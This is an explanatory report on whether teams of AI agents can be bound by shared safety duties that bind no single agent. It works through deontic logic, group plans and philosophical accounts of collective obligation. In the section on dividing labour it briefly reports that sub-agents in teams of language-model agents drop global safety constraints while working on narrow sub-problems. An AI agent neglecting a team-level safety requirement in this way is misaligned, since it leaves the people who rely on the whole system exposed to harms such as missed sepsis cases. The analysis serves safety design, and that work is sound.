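# Shared safety duties in teams of AI agents: can the group be bound when no single agent is?

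## What a shared safety duty is

A shared safety duty is a requirement on what a group of agents does together, rather than on any one of them. For example, the requirement that two servers must never restart at once rules out one combination of events but leaves open which server restarts first, or whether either restarts at all. Another example is the requirement that a hospital's triage software, written by a team of AI agents that each wrote only part of it, must not miss cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

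Crews and committees have always had duties of this form. These duties matter for AI because developers now put several agents on one job, and a group of agents can cause a harm that no member would have caused alone. The claim that such a duty binds the group without binding any single agent in it can mean at least three different things, and an argument for one of them often doesn't support the others.

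### Agents, joint actions and safe sets

In most current work, an AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the result, and repeats. This software, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command, and feeds the results back as input. By this definition, a language model that answers one question and stops is not an agent. Chess engines and self-driving cars do have such a loop, and some of the theory of shared duties concerns vehicles and robots.

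When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs we would associate with planning if a person had produced them. They imply nothing about intent or moral agency. The word "duty" needs the same care. An engineer who writes that an agent ought to wait is usually stating a specification. Whether a software agent, or a team of them, can owe anything in the moral sense is a separate and harder question.

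A multi-agent system is a set of two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. Two agents that write to the same folder form one, even if they never talk to each other. In consultations with industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found few organisations that deliberately connected their agents, except in coding tools where one agent starts several workers and gives each a sub-task. But agents acting for different people in an organisation could affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code, so a shared duty can matter even between agents that nobody set up as a team.

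When several agents act at once, the effect of one agent's action generally depends on what the others do. For this reason, *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (2011) models changes in the state of the world as the result of joint actions, not individual ones. A joint action is a list (*a₁*, …, *aₙ*) with one entry per agent, where each *aᵢ* is drawn from agent *i*'s set of choices *Aᵢ* and may be "do nothing". The safe set is the collection of joint actions that satisfy the duty, and a breach is any joint action outside it.

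This is enough to describe a simple shared duty, but in realistic cases what is safe now may not be safe in an hour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) therefore lets the safe set vary with the state of the environment and expresses duties in temporal logic. The example below holds the state fixed and covers a single moment.

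### Two servers and three duties

Two agents, A and B, each run one of the two servers behind an online service. In a given maintenance window, each agent chooses to restart its server (1) or wait (0) without seeing the other's choice. There are four possible joint actions, written as pairs, so (1,0) means that A restarts while B waits.

A server is down while it restarts, but either server can carry the service alone, so users notice an outage only if both restart together. There is also a security fix to install. It sits in a component that the two servers share, and a restart of either one puts it into force. These facts give three possible duties:

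| Duty | What it is for | Safe set | Breached by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not both | Avoids an outage | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | (1,1) |
| At least one | Installs the security fix | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (0,0) |
| Exactly one | Does both | (1,0), (0,1) | (0,0), (1,1) |

The third safe set contains the joint actions that are in both of the first two. "Not both" has the same structure as the opening example in Adalat and colleagues, where two agents each pick 0 or 1 and the only unsafe outcome is both picking 1.

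System administrators already use rules of the first kind, without any AI. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, lets the owner of an application set a "disruption budget", which limits how many copies of the application may be down at the same time through voluntary disruptions such as maintenance. The budget does not specify which copies must stay up. Microsoft documents a tool that checks every 60 minutes by default for machines that need a reboot after an update. It places a lock on a machine that is due, to signal that only one should reboot at a time.

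Everyday rules take the same forms. *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2014) gives two examples. A shop's rule that no more than three children may enter together applies "not both" to a larger group. A rule that a project team's members must file a report within 48 hours of a meeting is a version of "at least one", because one report from any member puts the whole team in compliance. *Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety* (2018) gives an example of "exactly one". Two vehicles can each keep their lane or change it, and they avoid a collision only if exactly one of them changes.

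### Why designers state a duty for the group

An operator could give each agent its own rule instead of a shared duty. Telling both agents always to wait prevents the outage, but then neither ever installs the fix. Telling A to restart and B to wait satisfies all three duties, and is probably what a sensible operator would do in a window where everything works. But if A has crashed or is halfway through a job that must not stop, this rule leaves the service unpatched even though B could have restarted safely. A duty stated for the pair allows both (1,0) and (0,1), and leaves the choice to whoever knows more at the time.

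Whether A can safely restart often depends on what B is doing. Under the "not both" rule, a restart by A is harmless if B waits but causes the outage if B also restarts. The rule allows more than one safe pair of actions, so somebody or something still has to settle which pair will happen. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes how, if nothing does, two agents can each select a rational action and still produce a joint action outside the permitted set.

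The other reason is division of labour. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) set up a software team to build a sepsis classifier. A project-manager agent breaks the job into eight modules and gives each to a different coding agent. In the basic version, the coders cannot communicate directly with one another. Whether the finished program catches enough sepsis cases depends on all eight modules and on how they fit together. Here a "choice" is a whole piece of code, and the safe set is too large to write out. But as with the two servers, a combination of modules is safe or unsafe, and a coder who has seen only one module usually cannot tell which.

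A standard that applies only to modules therefore does not cover the safety of the whole system. Teams of language-model agents do tend to neglect it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to sub-agents reasoning about narrow sub-problems and dropping global constraints. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that designers should stop treating the good behaviour of each agent as a substitute for that of the system. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, also starts from the premise that individually safe and reliable agents do not necessarily make a safe and reliable system. A shared duty at least states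 the missing standard, but stating it does not ensure that any agent will act on it.

### Duty and blame

The word "responsibility" has two meanings that people easily confuse when discussing groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes responsibility as an obligation, such as a country's responsibility to assist an ally, from the question of whether someone can properly be held accountable for what they did. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) makes the distinction by time. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to bring about or prevent some state of affairs, while backward-looking responsibility means being held accountable for something that has already happened. Designers often use the backward-looking kind to decide on sanctions or rewards.

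Philosophers who write about groups sometimes use "forward-looking" more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), it concerns what a group can be expected to do to remedy a harm and prevent it from recurring. A shared safety duty is forward-looking in the wider sense, because it applies before anything has gone wrong. This report uses "blame" for the backward-looking question of who is answerable after something goes wrong.

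In the server example, an agent can be careless without the pair breaching its duty, and the pair can breach its duty with a good excuse. Suppose the duty is "not both", A restarts without considering B, and B happens to wait. The pair has met its duty, so there is no breach to answer for, however careless A was. Now suppose a faulty maintenance script forces both servers to restart while both agents are trying to wait. The service goes down, which the duty was meant to prevent, but the agents have about the strongest excuse there is, because they were compelled.

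Blame can also fall on someone other than whoever was supposed to act. Aldewereld and colleagues distinguish the addressees of a rule, the actors who should carry it out, and the "responsibles", who see that it is upheld and may face sanctions from others if it is not. Children under 16 must attend school, for example, but their parents take the blame if they stay away. A removal company that has contracted to move a piano may need a subcontractor to do the lifting, but it still answers to the customer. Aldewereld and colleagues point out that merely saying a group should achieve some outcome doesn't settle who must act or who is to blame.

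With AI agents, there is another reason to expect that whoever has a duty may not be the one who answers for a breach of it. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, much as a manager answers for the people in a team. So A might be the agent that should have waited, while the company that deployed A might have to answer for the outage.

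### Three readings of "without binding any single agent"

On the *outcome reading*, the phrase means that no agent must secure the outcome alone. Under "exactly one", neither agent could do so, because B can spoil the outcome by making the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. Under "not both", A can guarantee success by waiting, but the duty does not require it to do so, and A may restart so long as B waits. This reading is unremarkable in ordinary speech. According to *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* (2020), people commonly attribute an obligation to a group even when no member has an obligation to do the thing in question, although such talk can look problematic if the group is not itself a moral agent.

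Under the stronger *action reading*, the duty neither requires nor forbids any particular action by any agent. In the table, each of the three duties has a safe pair in which A restarts and another in which A waits, and the same is true of B. The safe sets alone therefore don't single out a choice for either agent.

But once the operator and the agents settle on a plan, such as "A restarts this week, B next week", B ought to wait this week as its part in the plan. This is a member obligation, which is what an agent ought to do as its part in a plan by which its group meets a shared duty. The term comes from moral philosophy, where *Distributing Collective Obligation* uses it for the obligations that members have because their collective has an obligation. An individual obligation is what an agent ought to do regardless of its groups' obligations. For example, if A must never delete customer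 records, that holds whether or not B exists.

The plan also shows that the outcome reading and the action reading are different claims. Under "exactly one", the plan gives each agent a required action, so the action reading is false. The outcome reading is still true, because A's restart produces the right result only if B waits, and neither agent has to secure the result alone. In this example, the action reading cannot be true while the outcome reading is false. An agent that had to guarantee "not both" alone would have to wait, since waiting is its only way to guarantee it, and so it would have a required action.

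The *answerability reading* is that no agent answers for a breach. Whether that is true depends on the test for blame, which the safe set does not specify. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use a demanding test, on which an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. If no agent meets this test for a breach, there is what they call a responsibility gap. Suppose both servers restart under "not both", with no plan in place. A could have prevented the outage by waiting, and so could B, so both are responsible on this test, even though neither was required to wait. The answerability reading is therefore false in this case, although the action reading is true.

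An agent can also have a required action when no agent is answerable for the outcome. An operator might order B to wait and announce that the company, never an agent, will answer for outages. The two vehicles on the road are harder to classify. If they collide, the 2018 analysis finds that the fault cannot be put on one vehicle alone, because from each vehicle's point of view its own action was safe as long as the other responded appropriately. It attributes the fault to both vehicles' failure to negotiate. That sounds like blame for the pair, but it might equally be blame for each vehicle for not negotiating.

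## The logic of group obligations: when the group ought to and no member does

The three safe sets do not determine what A and B each ought to do. Deriving an obligation for anyone from a set of safe joint actions requires a further rule, and philosophers disagree about what such a rule would show. Individualists hold that a statement about what a group ought to do is equivalent to some set of statements about what its members ought to do. Collectivists deny this. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, recast the dispute in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and sided with the collectivists.

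The logic starts from assumptions that favour the individualist. It treats a group as just a set of individuals, and a group action as a list of individual actions, one per member. Any collection of individuals counts as a group, though whether an unorganised collection can owe anything is a separate dispute. So if group obligations still don't reduce to individual ones, the reason can't be that the group is something beyond its members.

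### From safe joint actions to obligations

The logic adapts earlier work by the philosopher John Horty and belongs to the family of "stit" logics, short for "sees to it that". Its models, which Tamminga and Hindriks call deontic game models, have four parts: a finite set of agents, a finite list of available actions for each agent, a function *d* that gives every joint action the value 1 if it is ideal by some moral code and 0 if it is not, and a record of which statements are true at each joint action. For a shared safety duty, "ideal" can mean "in the safe set", so *d* is 1 for a safe joint action and 0 for a breach.

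An agent or group sees to it that a statement *p* is true if its own part of the joint action is enough to make *p* true, whatever anyone else does. By waiting, A sees to it that the servers do not both restart. If A restarts and B waits, the pair sees to it that exactly one server restarts, but neither agent does so alone. This definition mostly resolves the philosopher Christopher Kutz's puzzle about how two people can together see to something without each of them seeing to it.

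To rank the actions open to a group *G*, let *x* and *y* be two such actions, and let *c* be any combination of choices by the agents outside *G*. Then *x* weakly dominates *y* if *d*(*x*, *c*) ≥ *d*(*y*, *c*) for every *c*. It strongly dominates *y* if, in addition, *y* does not weakly dominate *x*, which means that *x* never does worse than *y* and does better for at least one *c*. Game theorists usually call this second relation "weak dominance". An action is optimal for *G* if no other action open to *G* strongly dominates it.

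A group *G* then ought to see to it that *p* if and only if *p* is true whenever *G* performs one of its optimal actions, whatever the outsiders do. The same condition applies to individuals, treated as groups of one. A group that includes everybody has no outsiders, so its optimal actions are the safe joint actions, if there are any.

### The three server duties

The following table applies Tamminga and Hindriks's definitions to the running example, though they do not discuss servers themselves. Each cell in the two middle columns gives the value of *d* if B waits, followed by its value if B restarts.

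| Duty | A restarts | A waits | A's optimal actions | The pair's optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not both | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | wait | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| At least one | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | restart | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) |
| Exactly one | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | restart, wait | (1,0), (0,1) |

Under "not both", waiting is safe whatever B does, while restarting is safe only if B waits. Waiting therefore strongly dominates restarting, so A ought to wait, and by symmetry so should B. Since A's waiting is enough to prevent the outage, A also ought, on its own, to see to it that the servers do not both restart. This requirement comes from the ranking and not from the safe set alone. The ranking treats A as having no assurance about what B will do, so A must take the action that is safe either way.

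The case is reversed when the fix needs at least one agent to restart. If A restarts, the fix is installed whatever B does, but if A waits, it is installed only if B restarts. The same reasoning applies to B, so each agent ought to restart.

The result changes under "exactly one". Restarting is right for A if B waits, and waiting is right if B restarts. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal for A, and A has no obligation to restart, to wait, or to see to it that exactly one server restarts. The same goes for B. But every optimal action of the pair includes exactly one restart, so the pair ought to see to it that exactly one server restarts, even though neither member ought to. Strictly speaking, A still has trivial obligations to see to things that are true at every joint action, such as that A either restarts or waits. Tamminga and Hindriks mention a variant of the operator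 that excludes these.

Whether a team can be bound when no single agent is depends on the form of the duty. A team can meet "not both" or "at least one" if every agent does what it individually ought to. Under "exactly one", each agent can choose either action without violating any individual obligation, but two of the four possible results, both acting and neither acting, breach the team's duty.

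The combined duty binds the individuals less than its two parts do because the parts, taken alone, oblige A to do opposite things. When both apply, A has no action that is safe regardless of what B does.

### What passes between groups and their subgroups

Tamminga and Hindriks prove several theorems about how obligations at different levels are related. If a group ought to see to something, it is able to see to it. If it ought to see to two things at once, it ought to see to each. Whatever a subgroup sees to, any larger group containing it also sees to, even if the additional members do nothing useful. But a larger group can see to something that none of its subgroups sees to.

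An individual can have an obligation that its group lacks. Under "not both", A ought to see to it that A waits, but the pair has no such obligation, because A does not wait in (1,0), which is one of the pair's optimal actions. A group can also have an obligation that its members lack, as under "exactly one". The models in the paper's proofs have the same structure as these two cases, except that the names of one agent's actions are swapped in the second.

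If a group ought to see to it that *p*, none of its subgroups ought to see to it that *p* is false. Two groups with no members in common cannot have contradictory obligations either.

Two groups that share a member can have conflicting obligations. Suppose a person is drowning off the coast. Angela is a strong swimmer, Bob a moderate one, and Charlotte a weak one, but only Charlotte can operate the motorised dinghy. Angela and Bob can save the person by both swimming out, and Bob and Charlotte can do so by taking the dinghy. For Angela and Bob, swimming out together works whatever Charlotte does, while the success of anything else they might do depends on her, so as a pair they ought to swim. By the same reasoning, Bob and Charlotte ought to take the dinghy and not swim, but Bob cannot both swim out with Angela and take the dinghy with Charlotte.

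The trio has no obligation either way about whether Bob swims, because either rescue would do. Tamminga and Hindriks prove more generally that where two subgroups have contradictory obligations about *p*, no group containing both has an obligation about *p* either way. Considering the larger group therefore removes the contradiction, but it doesn't tell Bob what to do. A software agent that belongs to two teams could find itself in the same position, and somebody would have to choose between two acceptable plans.

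### Plans and member obligations

In this theory, a plan is a non-empty set of the group's optimal actions that the members publicly adopt and then act on. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf (2017) had earlier studied when such plans succeed in coordinating people. A member meets its member obligation if it performs its part of one of the plan's group actions, and its individual obligation if it performs one of its own optimal actions.

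An agent can meet its individual obligation without meeting its member obligation, and vice versa. In the "exactly one" case, the plan is that A restarts and B waits. If A waits instead, it meets its individual obligation, because both of its actions are optimal for it, but fails its member obligation. In the seaside version, Angela and Bob succeed only if both swim or both take the dinghy, and Angela takes the dinghy after agreeing to swim.

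It is not necessary either. Under "at least one", A individually ought to restart. Suppose the plan is that B restarts and A waits, perhaps because A's server is busy. A then meets its member obligation by waiting, which it individually ought not to do. "Not both" yields a similar clash if the plan is for A to restart. This does not break the rule against contradictions between groups and subgroups, because the conflict comes from the plan, and the pair never had an obligation that A in particular should wait or restart. Tamminga and Hindriks allow that either obligation may outweigh the other, depending on the reasons behind them.

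A plan can fail even when each agent does its part of a group action in it. Suppose the agents adopt the plan {(1,0), (0,1)} for "exactly one", which amounts to agreeing that one of them will restart. If A restarts, following (1,0), and B restarts, following (0,1), the service goes down. An operator who only repeats the shared duty to the team has given it this plan.

The remedy is closedness, a property that goes back to John Nash's 1951 work on games. A plan is closed if, whenever a member swaps its part in one of the plan's group actions for its part in another, the result is still in the plan. A plan with a single group action is closed. Under "not both", the plan {(0,0), (1,0)}, which requires B to wait and leaves A free, is also closed. If everyone meets the member obligations of a closed plan, the group is certain to meet its own obligation.

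In effect, a closed plan gives each agent its own list of permitted actions, and any combination of choices from the lists is safe. Engineers use the same idea when they write contracts for interacting agents. A closed plan must restrict at least one agent, because if every agent's list contained all of its actions, the plan would allow every joint action, including the breaches. For "not both", restricting one of the two agents is enough. For "exactly one", the only closed plans are (1,0) alone and (0,1) alone, so both agents end up with a required action. The action reading of "no agent is bound" can therefore be true of a duty, but it stops being true once the agents adopt a closed plan.

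Closedness also helps explain failures. If a group with a plan fails in its obligation, either the plan was not closed and everyone may have followed it, or the plan was closed and at least one member departed from it. An investigator needs a closed plan to say that the group would have succeeded if everyone had done their part.

### Are the members bound after all?

An individualist will reply that this amounts to conceding the point. Once a plan exists, each member has an obligation, and if the plan is closed and all of them meet their obligations, the group meets its own. It is then hard to see what the group owes beyond what its members owe.

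Tamminga and Hindriks answer that reducing group obligations to member obligations requires an equivalence, but the implication runs only from the members meeting their obligations to the group meeting its own. Suppose a pair of agents ought to ensure that exactly one server restarts, and the plan is that A restarts and B waits. If A waits and B restarts instead, neither has met its member obligation, yet the pair has met its group obligation. Even the implication that holds requires the plan to be closed, which is a property of the combination rather than of any one member.

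Their deeper answer concerns where member obligations come from. A member works out its part by first asking which joint actions would be best for the group and then reasoning back to its own contribution, a procedure philosophers call "we-reasoning". In this reasoning, the group's obligation comes before the member's. The examples above also count against the individualist claim that member obligations are just individual obligations under another name, because an agent can meet either one while failing in the other.

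These answers seem right as far as they go, but they refute only a claim of logical equivalence. They do not show that the members have no obligations, since the collectivism that Tamminga and Hindriks defend is compatible with every member having a required action. The answers also assume, rather than derive, that members who adopt a plan for a morally significant outcome ought to contribute to it. Anyone who doubts that agreeing to a plan creates an obligation will find no argument for it in the logic.

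The individualist can give a better reply, though it works only under "exactly one": once a plan is publicly adopted, member obligations become ordinary individual ones. Tamminga and Duijf also studied how the public adoption of a plan changes the context in which individuals decide. Under "exactly one", if A can count on B to wait, the cases in which B restarts drop out of the table. Restarting is then A's only optimal action, so A has an individual obligation to restart, and a separate category of member obligation looks unnecessary. Under "at least one", if the plan is that B restarts and A waits, and A can count on B, the duty is met whether or not A restarts too. Both of A's actions are then optimal, so A has no individual obligation to wait, but it still has a member obligation to wait. The plan can therefore require more of an agent than the agent's own situation does, even after the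 agent has taken everyone else's compliance into account.

### Why facts about individuals do not settle it

In *Conditional Expressivity and Collective Deontic Admissibility*, Van De Putte, Duijf and Tamminga (2025) strengthened an earlier result of theirs that excludes many of the ways an individualist might try to capture what the group does with more complicated statements about individuals. They examine which other statements could imply or rule out a statement of the form "group *G* performs an admissible action", where "admissible" means the same as "optimal" above.

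Suppose a language can express only ordinary facts, what is necessary, what each agent sees to, and whether each agent performs an admissible individual action. For any group *G* of two or more agents, no consistent set of statements in that language implies either that *G* acts admissibly or that it does not. Adding background assumptions does not help if they too are only about individuals. Settling the question requires a language that can describe the admissibility of a larger group containing *G*. A team that includes every agent in the situation has no larger group containing it, so even complete information about the admissibility of every sub-team leaves open whether the whole team acted admissibly.

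The proof constructs pairs of situations that cannot be distinguished in the individual language. In the server example with "not both", suppose both agents wait, so that each acts admissibly and so does the pair. Now suppose each agent also has to write a handover file in one of two formats. If the formats match, the joint action is as safe or unsafe as before, and if they differ, it is a breach. Neither format is better for A, since each matches one of B's two choices, and waiting with either format is admissible for A. If both agents wait but choose different formats, every statement in the individual language that was true before is still true, including that each agent acted admissibly. But the pair has breached its duty when it could easily have met it.

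A second construction always counts mismatched formats as safe, and it turns a failing pair into a successful one in the same way. Adding a name for the formats to the language does not solve the problem in general, because we can repeat the construction with another choice that has to match.

Van De Putte and colleagues rule out only a statement in the individual vocabulary that would determine, for every table of safe joint actions, whether the team complied. An operator who has the full table can look up the answer, and a richer vocabulary that still counts as individualist might succeed where this one fails. For an auditor, though, a log showing that every agent made an individually defensible choice is not by itself evidence that the team met its duty.

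### How much depends on the idealisations

Tamminga and Hindriks acknowledge their simplifications and describe the logic as a first step. Some of these simplifications matter a good deal for the server results.

The logic of group obligations assumes a single moral code. Suppose that "not both" comes from the team in charge of uptime and "at least one" from the security team, and that nobody has combined them. By the first code A ought to wait, and by the second A ought to restart, so A's obligations contradict each other. Merging the two codes into "exactly one" removes the contradiction, but then A has no individual obligation and the agents need a plan. The logic applies after the codes have been merged, and in a real organisation merging them may be most of the work.

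They also assume that everything happens at one moment. Suppose instead that, under "exactly one", A moves first and B can see the result. Once A has restarted, only B's waiting is ideal, so B ought to wait. The gap between what the pair ought to do and what its members ought to do lasts only until the first move. This suggests that taking turns is an easy fix wherever agents can see what the others have done.

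*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) relaxes this assumption in a different logic, which tracks commitments as agents make, change and cancel them. Each agent's own commitment is a point, and joint commitments are the lines, triangles and higher-dimensional shapes that connect the points. A pair is jointly committed to something if it holds in every configuration that contains both of their points. In one example, neither *a* nor *b* is committed alone to both taking part, because each agent's point also belongs to a configuration in which the other does not take part. As a pair they are committed to it, because both take part in every configuration that contains both points. So a group can be bound to something that binds neither member alone, and this pattern does not depend on the details of dominance. However, the logic covers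 commitments that rest on earlier communication between the agents, not obligations that follow from a moral code. It therefore assigns no joint commitments to two agents that share a calendar but have never exchanged a message.

Binary ideality is the most fragile assumption. Under "not both", A ought to wait only because *d* treats all three safe joint actions as equally good. Suppose a single restart is slightly better than none, say 1.01 against 1, with an outage still at 0. Restarting is then better than waiting if B waits and worse if B restarts, so neither action dominates and A is no longer obliged to wait. A designer might well find it alarming that so small a benefit can cancel a safety obligation. Other logics in this tradition routinely use graded values. For example, *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) assigns each possible course of events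 a real-number utility. With such values, the designer has to keep the safety requirement separate from the benefits so that it isn't traded off against them.

The last assumption is that once the members adopt a plan, it is common knowledge among them, meaning that all of them know it, all know that all know it, and so on. Teams of software agents cannot take this for granted. Suppose the plan is that A restarts and B waits, but the message to B gets lost and B restarts too. By the definition, B has failed in its member obligation, though it could not have known what that obligation was. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* makes the distinction needed here, with separate operators for what an agent ought to do objectively and what it ought to do given what it knows.

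Whether a team has a joint commitment also depends on how its agents communicate. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana describe three friends planning a party who confirm with one another privately, two at a time. Each pair then has a joint commitment, but the three together do not. By that analysis, agents that only send messages in pairs would not have a commitment as a team, even if they all intended the same thing.

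Without common knowledge, an agent has to act on its best guess about the others. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) adds an obligation based on such beliefs, so that an agent ought to bring about the effects of whatever actions are optimal given what it believes. In the server example, suppose a single restart has the value 10, no restart 6 and an outage 0, and let *q* be the probability A assigns to B's restarting. Waiting then has an expected value of 6(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, or 6 + 4*q*, and restarting has 10(1 − *q*). Waiting is better whenever *q* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. So beliefs can give A an individual obligation under "exactly one" where dominance gives it none. But if A and B each think the other is equally likely to restart or wait, both ought to wait, and when they do, neither installs the fix.

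## Which groups can owe a duty, and whether a team of AI agents is one

The logic of group obligations does not settle whether the pair of A and B can owe anything. Moral philosophers debate that question, mostly for groups of people with no organisation, such as strangers on a beach. Many AI teams are more organised than those strangers but less organised than a company.

### The case for requiring a decision procedure

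The philosopher Stephanie Collins imagines a drowning swimmer whom the people on a beach can save only by forming a human chain. She thinks that each of them ought to work towards the rescue, but that the beachgoers as a group have no duty to carry it out. A duty is a duty to do something, only agents can do things, and the beachgoers together are not an agent. Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, also suggests that a duty serves as an input to its bearer's own decisions, so a group with no way of making decisions cannot use one.

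Collins calls a group that can bear duties a "collective". Its members are agents united under a group-level decision procedure that runs more or less rationally and can take moral considerations into account. The members must be committed, at least tacitly, to abiding by the results. The group's decisions must derive from what the members do, but through a process different from the one any member uses when deciding for itself. Carrying out a decision must require the members to act in ways that are also attributable to the group.

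This standard is easy to meet. Three friends who choose where to have lunch by talking until nobody objects are a collective. They may choose pizza even though none of them wants it, because each misjudged what the others would like.

Groups without such a procedure come in two kinds. The members of a "coalition", such as environmentalists, openly share a goal and are disposed to respond to one another in pursuing it. Any other collection of agents is a "combination". Collins holds that neither kind can have a duty of its own. She takes "the sunbathers ought to rescue the swimmer" to mean that each sunbather ought to act in response to the others with the aim of a rescue. In earlier work she described this as a duty to "collectivise", meaning to help set up a procedure by which the group could act.

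Sean Aas, in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, objects that duties to organise give the wrong account of a beach full of lazy people who let a swimmer drown when a rescue would have been easy. Because everyone is lazy, no one could have achieved anything by trying to organise the rest, so it is hard to see why anyone had a duty to try. Yet something plainly went wrong, and Aas concludes that the group failed to do what it ought to have done.

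The objection is strongest against a duty to organise people who refuse to be organised. It is weaker against a duty to respond to others, because someone who would have ignored a call for help has a fault even if nobody calls. Aas's own explanation also relies on a claim about individuals, that each ought to have been willing to help if the others were.

### Groups that could act but have not organised

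Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, gives probably the best example on the other side. The roof of a shared office starts to collapse, and the person who needs to know can only be reached by email. One of the two occupants can describe the damage but cannot use email, while the other can use email but knows nothing about roofs. Wringe thinks that the two together have an obligation to send a warning before a passer-by gets hurt, and that this explains why one ought to dictate and the other to type. If they swapped abilities, they would swap tasks, but the pair would still have the same obligation. He infers that the pair's obligation is more basic than the individual ones.

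An individualist can reply that each occupant simply has a duty to cooperate with whoever can help prevent a harm. Wringe answers that people in that office would naturally think "we have a problem", not "I have a problem, so I must find a helper". But the exchange of abilities doesn't favour either account, since a general duty to cooperate would also survive it. Wringe's answer therefore rests on how people ordinarily see such situations, which he regards as good but defeasible evidence.

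Wringe answers the objection that only agents can bear duties by arguing that a group need only be capable of becoming an agent. The office pair meets this condition before they have spoken to each other. Wringe adds that if only groups that had already organised could have actual duties, members could reduce their moral burden by making sure their group never organised. An operator of AI agents could likewise escape a shared duty by never letting its agents communicate. Collins can also close this loophole, because on her view members have duties to organise before the group has a procedure.

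Aas builds his account from what must be true of the members. He imagines the bodyguards of the emperor Caligula, who could assassinate him together but not singly, and who cannot safely discuss it. No guard ought to strike first, since a failed attempt would be horrible for him and he cannot be confident that the others would join in. But a guard who would hang back even if he knew that the others were acting is at fault. So Aas conjectures that a group ought to do something if and only if two conditions hold:

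- each member ought to be prepared to do its part if it becomes sufficiently certain that enough others will do theirs;
- if the members are all prepared in this way, the group is sufficiently likely to succeed.

This allows some unorganised groups to have duties, but not all. The beachgoers have none if the water is full of sharks, if too few of them can swim, or if they share no language to coordinate in. Collins could accept everything Aas says about the individuals and still deny that the group has a further duty. The disagreement would then be partly about what to call a pattern of individual duties. It would still make a practical difference, because Aas asks whether willing members would succeed, while Collins asks whether they have a procedure.

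Much of this literature goes back to a 1970 paper by Virginia Held. In her example, seven strangers are in a subway car when one of them attacks the smallest and, over several minutes, strangles him. None of the five onlookers could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more almost certainly could have. On Doan's summary, Held thinks even a random collection of people can sometimes be responsible for not acting collectively. When it is less obvious what they should do together, Held blames them for not organising themselves to decide.

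The usual reply is that each of the five onlookers was at fault for not calling out or stepping forward, and that once we have blamed them all, there is nothing left to blame the group for. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* defends Held by focusing on knowledge instead of organisation. It argues that strangers can properly be blamed jointly if they have the right practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, likewise suggests looking first at what the members know, rather than at which of Collins's three kinds of group they belong to.

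Held's case is about blame, however, and Collins warns against reading a theory of duties off a theory of blame.

### From the group's duty to somebody's task

Even if a group can owe something, its members may not know what to do. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, compares the problem to a birthday party at which the guests together have a claim to the whole cake. To know how much to take, each guest needs what Schulz calls a "distributive scheme", such as a rule that everyone gets an equal slice.

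He argues that a moral obligation has to guide action. A group acts only if some of its members do, and a member can act directly only on a conclusion about what that member should do. If someone asks "what ought I to do about climate change?", the reply "we ought to stop it" may be true, but it doesn't answer the question. Suppose a student society ought to organise a protest. One member might get the permits, another run the publicity and a third paint the banner, but the society would fulfil its duty equally well if they swapped jobs.

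Duties to organise also face this problem. Schulz allows that each member may have a duty to see to it that the group does what it ought, but that duty only requires the members to work out a division of labour and does not specify one. Aas's duty of readiness has the same gap, since a member cannot be ready to do its part without some idea of what its part is.

In the server example, "exactly one" allows two allocations. If a restart would log out some of A's customers but none of B's, choosing between them is partly a question of fairness to those customers, and a theory of who bears the duty doesn't settle that question.

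### What would make an AI team an agent

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. The entity must have states that represent how things are, states that encode its goals, and a capacity to act on its environment to pursue those goals in light of what it represents. Companies and nation-states can meet these conditions, and so can robots. The pedestrians on a street do not, because treating them as one agent does not help explain what happens there. Workers on strike do not form a group agent just by acting together.

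List argues that we should believe in group agents when we cannot explain a group's behaviour without them. A group that votes can come to hold a view that none of its members holds. The following table adapts a standard example, which Schulz also uses, to three AI agents that review a piece of software. The team's rule is to release the software only if it is accurate, private and reliable.

| | Accurate? | Private? | Reliable? | Release? |
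|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority on each requirement | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each reviewer, deciding alone, would block the release, but the team releases the software if it votes on each requirement separately and then applies its rule. Predicting what this team will do therefore requires knowing its procedure as well as its members' conclusions.

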